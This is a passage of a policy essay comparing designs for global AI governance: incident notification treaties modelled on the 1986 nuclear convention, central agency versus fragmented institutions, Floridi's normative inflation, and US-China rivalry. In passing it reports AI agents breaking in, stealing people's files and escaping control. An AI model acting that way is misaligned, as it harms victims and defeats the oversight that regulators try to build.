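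The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is less famous but fits AI incidents better. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. If an accident could send dangerous radiation across a country's borders, that country must tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed. A similar treaty on AI would also need national laws requiring developers to report incidents, because a government can only pass on what developers have told it.

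### What older institutions suggest

Cihon and colleagues worry that a central body would take too long to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Trade talks among 19 countries in 1947 took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree a cut of 38 per cent. That comparison exaggerates how much the number of parties slows negotiations, because the later round also covered services and patents and created the WTO. The Chernobyl convention shows that governments can act quickly when they are frightened and the treaty is narrow.

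States can also set up an international body quickly if they ask little of one another. China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and it held its first summit in Beijing in November 2026. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran used the meeting to propose an ethics department and call for fair access to models and computing power. Neither measure would give the organisation authority over a developer.

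A central body may also adapt badly. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to reform how it made rules. They also warn that a single institution gives lobbyists a single target, and cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, think an AI agency would be more vulnerable to corporate influence than the IAEA was, because technology companies have so much money at stake. But having many forums can also favour corporate lobbyists, since a large company can afford to send people to all of them and a campaign group often cannot.

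A single body would also have to choose between many members and strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement favored membership and kept most obligations non-binding so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States still left. Separate agreements can sometimes avoid this trade-off. Some scholars think the Asia-Pacific Partnership, an American-led group, helped climate policy by securing voluntary promises from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. For frontier AI, strict rules would probably keep the United States and China out, but rules weak enough for both to accept might do little for victims.

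The historical evidence on forum shopping and coordination is less clear. Forum shopping can weaken rules, but it can also get around a deadlock, as it did in the negotiations to ban landmines. Separate bodies can learn to work together without a central authority, and sometimes they merge. Many trade agreements gradually came together in the WTO, but only after decades in which governments shopped between forums or did nothing.

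Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could improve on fragmentation, but that a bad one could be worse. A weak agency can absorb the political attention that a better one would need, and a public failure can discourage governments from trying again. Cihon and colleagues recommend review dates and a modular structure, and in the meantime monitoring whether existing institutions contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps. Existing institutions did poorly at filling gaps in 2026. Speakers at the Security Council had asked for a common incident reporting system in September, but by early December no international body could require developers to use one.

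### Improving the existing institutions

Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen what they call a "weak regime complex" than replace it. A central agency, they argue, would face two obstacles. Governments do not trust one another to keep agreements about a technology that promises military and economic advantage, and international institutions already struggle with too many members, overlapping mandates and outdated procedures. The IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when governments broadly agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons. Roberts and colleagues see no such agreement about AI.

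The supply of the most advanced chips is an exception to their further claim that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that make nuclear material easier to control. A small number of factories make these chips, and the United States already restricts their export. An agency could use chip supply to find out who is training very large models, but it would be much less useful for tracing an agent that has already escaped.

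The Carnegie Endowment's paper argues that many institutions might suit AI because different bodies can work on science, standards, access to the technology and security at the same time. Each can have the members its task requires, including companies where that makes sense, and voluntary rules can start before anyone ratifies a treaty. According to the paper, however, nobody would be in charge of closing gaps, and rival powers could use competing institutions against each other.

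In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) compare this arrangement to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. If one forum is deadlocked, another can carry on, and governments can see which experiments work. They also warn that engineers had to add much of the internet's security later. But computers can choose among many routes because they share protocols for formatting data. AI regulators have no common format for incident reports, so the analogy supports having many bodies only if somebody first gets them to agree on one.

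Roberts and colleagues suggest practical repairs, such as shared targets, better exchange of information and procedures for resolving conflicts between institutions. They would have the OECD provide expert guidance for now, perhaps at the request of the G20, which includes China. The OECD has already done this on international tax. Their main precedent is climate policy, which turned to cities, companies and national pledges after the 2009 Copenhagen talks failed. This approach allows progress without a single agreement, but participants can avoid doing their share or break their promises. For someone whose files an AI agent has stolen, better coordination would help mainly if it got the evidence to a regulator or court that could act on it.

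The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats incompatible rules as less of a problem and predicts that companies that learn to navigate them will shape AI's future. Most victims, unlike large companies, can't afford lawyers to help them do that.

### Do more declarations mean less protection?

Luciano Floridi, a Yale philosopher who co-wrote *Global AI governance* with three others, has since become much more critical of the existing arrangement. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he argues that when governments keep issuing urgent declarations on AI without enforcing them, each new one has less influence, just as each banknote buys less when a central bank prints more money while the economy stays the same size. He calls this normative inflation. Unlike in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the danger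 is real every time, but people learn that nobody will do anything about it.

Floridi does not oppose all soft law. He calls it substitutive if it takes the place of binding rules and iterative if it leads towards them, as decades of voluntary data protection guidelines did before the EU's data protection law. He offers four indicators for telling the two apart while governments are still drafting. A text with none of them is almost certainly substitutive, though one with all four can still fail. The table applies the indicators to press descriptions of the September declaration.

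| Indicator | The September declaration | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| An expiry date or a review | None reported | No |
| A link to binding rules, with a timetable | UN members should explore an institution, with no reported deadline | Partly |
| Specific duties for identifiable actors | Tasks for companies, governments and UN members as groups | Partly |
| Monitoring or reporting | Governments should share incident reports, but nobody has to check that they do | Partly |

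This is better than the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which 88 countries and organisations adopted and which Floridi thinks meets none of the four. It is still much closer to substitutive soft law than to the first draft of a treaty.

The indicators are useful, but people can disagree about how to apply them. Floridi says UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics created no monitoring mechanism, although UNESCO asks its members to report on what they have done. Roberts and colleagues give a better reason for doubting the recommendation's influence. By early 2023, fewer than a quarter of the countries that had adopted it had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed.

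Floridi also argues that declarations can do harm by giving people a false sense of protection and using up campaigners' time. One of his examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used an unlawful calculation to demand money from welfare recipients. He says Australia had adopted AI ethics principles, but the government published them in November 2019, when the scheme had already been running for years, so they can't explain why nobody stopped it earlier. The Council of Europe's AI convention is also some evidence against his theory, since it is binding and followed years of voluntary principles. One treaty doesn't refute him, particularly as it may not yet be in force.

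For any attempt to concentrate authority, Floridi sets three design criteria:

- Delegated competence: some institution, or a coordinated group of them, must have a recognised mandate to set standards and act when somebody breaks them.
- Epistemic integration: it must combine knowledge about safety, rights, economics and security.
- Credible consequences: governments and companies must expect monitoring and, where necessary, sanctions.

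The UN's scientific panel meets the second criterion fairly well but fails the other two. The EU's AI Act comes closer, though it covers only one region and has little record of enforcement. The proposed agency could meet the first if governments let it make binding decisions, but its supporters have not said what would happen to a country or company that ignored it.

None of the criteria requires a single world regulator. Floridi would accept national authorities that recognise one another's decisions and coordinate enforcement, or narrow agreements on the most dangerous risks. His position is therefore closer to the 2024 paper's than his criticism of fragmentation suggests. He differs mainly in putting more weight on sanctions.

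### Do rival powers share a problem?

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) divides artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across many fields, into commercial systems and strategic systems, which states develop for military and intelligence purposes. Max thinks the debate about one body or many covers only the commercial kind, which overlapping institutions can govern. Strategic AI "escapes regime complexity altogether", he argues, because overlapping institutions form a regime complex only when they share a common problem, and military rivals have opposed goals. NATO and the Chinese armed forces, for example, are not trying to govern the same thing.

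Max is right that governments will not readily let outsiders inspect secret weapons programmes. But rivals can still share an interest in avoiding an accidental war, which is why Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. The American dialogue with China has a similar purpose. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent expected it to cover good practice in testing advanced models as well as alerts about serious incidents. After Trump and Xi met in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI.

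This counts against the claim that the two sides share no problems, but it is weak evidence that they can build an institution together. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Neither side has announced a way to check that the other keeps it. Max could fairly say that he would expect rivals to have some contact like this, but no transparency or verification.

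He is less convincing when he predicts that commercial cooperation and strategic rivalry can coexist indefinitely. His model is the EU and Russia, which kept trading energy through years of political crisis after 2014. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU cut Russia's share of its gas imports from about 45 per cent to less than 20 per cent in three years. The line between commercial and strategic AI may be just as unstable. OpenAI is a commercial developer, yet within weeks of its agents' break-in becoming public, governments were discussing such incidents as threats to national security.

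### Would the great powers accept a body that can bind them?

Most of the disagreement depends on whether the United States and China would accept binding decisions from a central agency. If they would, the case for creating one would be strong, and Cihon and colleagues' warnings would mainly be advice on how to design it. If they would not, the agency could still advise, collect information and bring governments together, but several institutions already do much of that.

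For now the answer seems to be no. The United States and China did not sign the September declaration, and neither did Britain, France or Italy. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A future president might be more willing, but a formal treaty would also need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. China has supported a larger role for the UN, but that does not commit it to admitting inspectors to its own laboratories.

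The United States can control its developers. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a June 2026 directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. An international agency could get the same result only if the United States gave it some of this power or agreed to use it on the agency's behalf.

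Great powers have sometimes agreed to international inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, inspectors visit private chemical plants in both the United States and China, which shows that commercial secrets need not make inspection impossible. But both governments had decided they could do without chemical weapons, and neither is likely to decide the same about frontier AI.

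A duty to report incidents would require much less of governments. The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents did not require any government to give up reactors or let foreigners run them, and an AI version could leave fines and compensation to national regulators and courts. The United States and China have already agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. Extending those alerts to other countries would test whether the two governments will accept even a modest duty to outsiders. Supporters could raise the idea at the General Assembly's informal meeting on responsible AI, planned for 15 December, or at the next Global Dialogue, due in May 2027.
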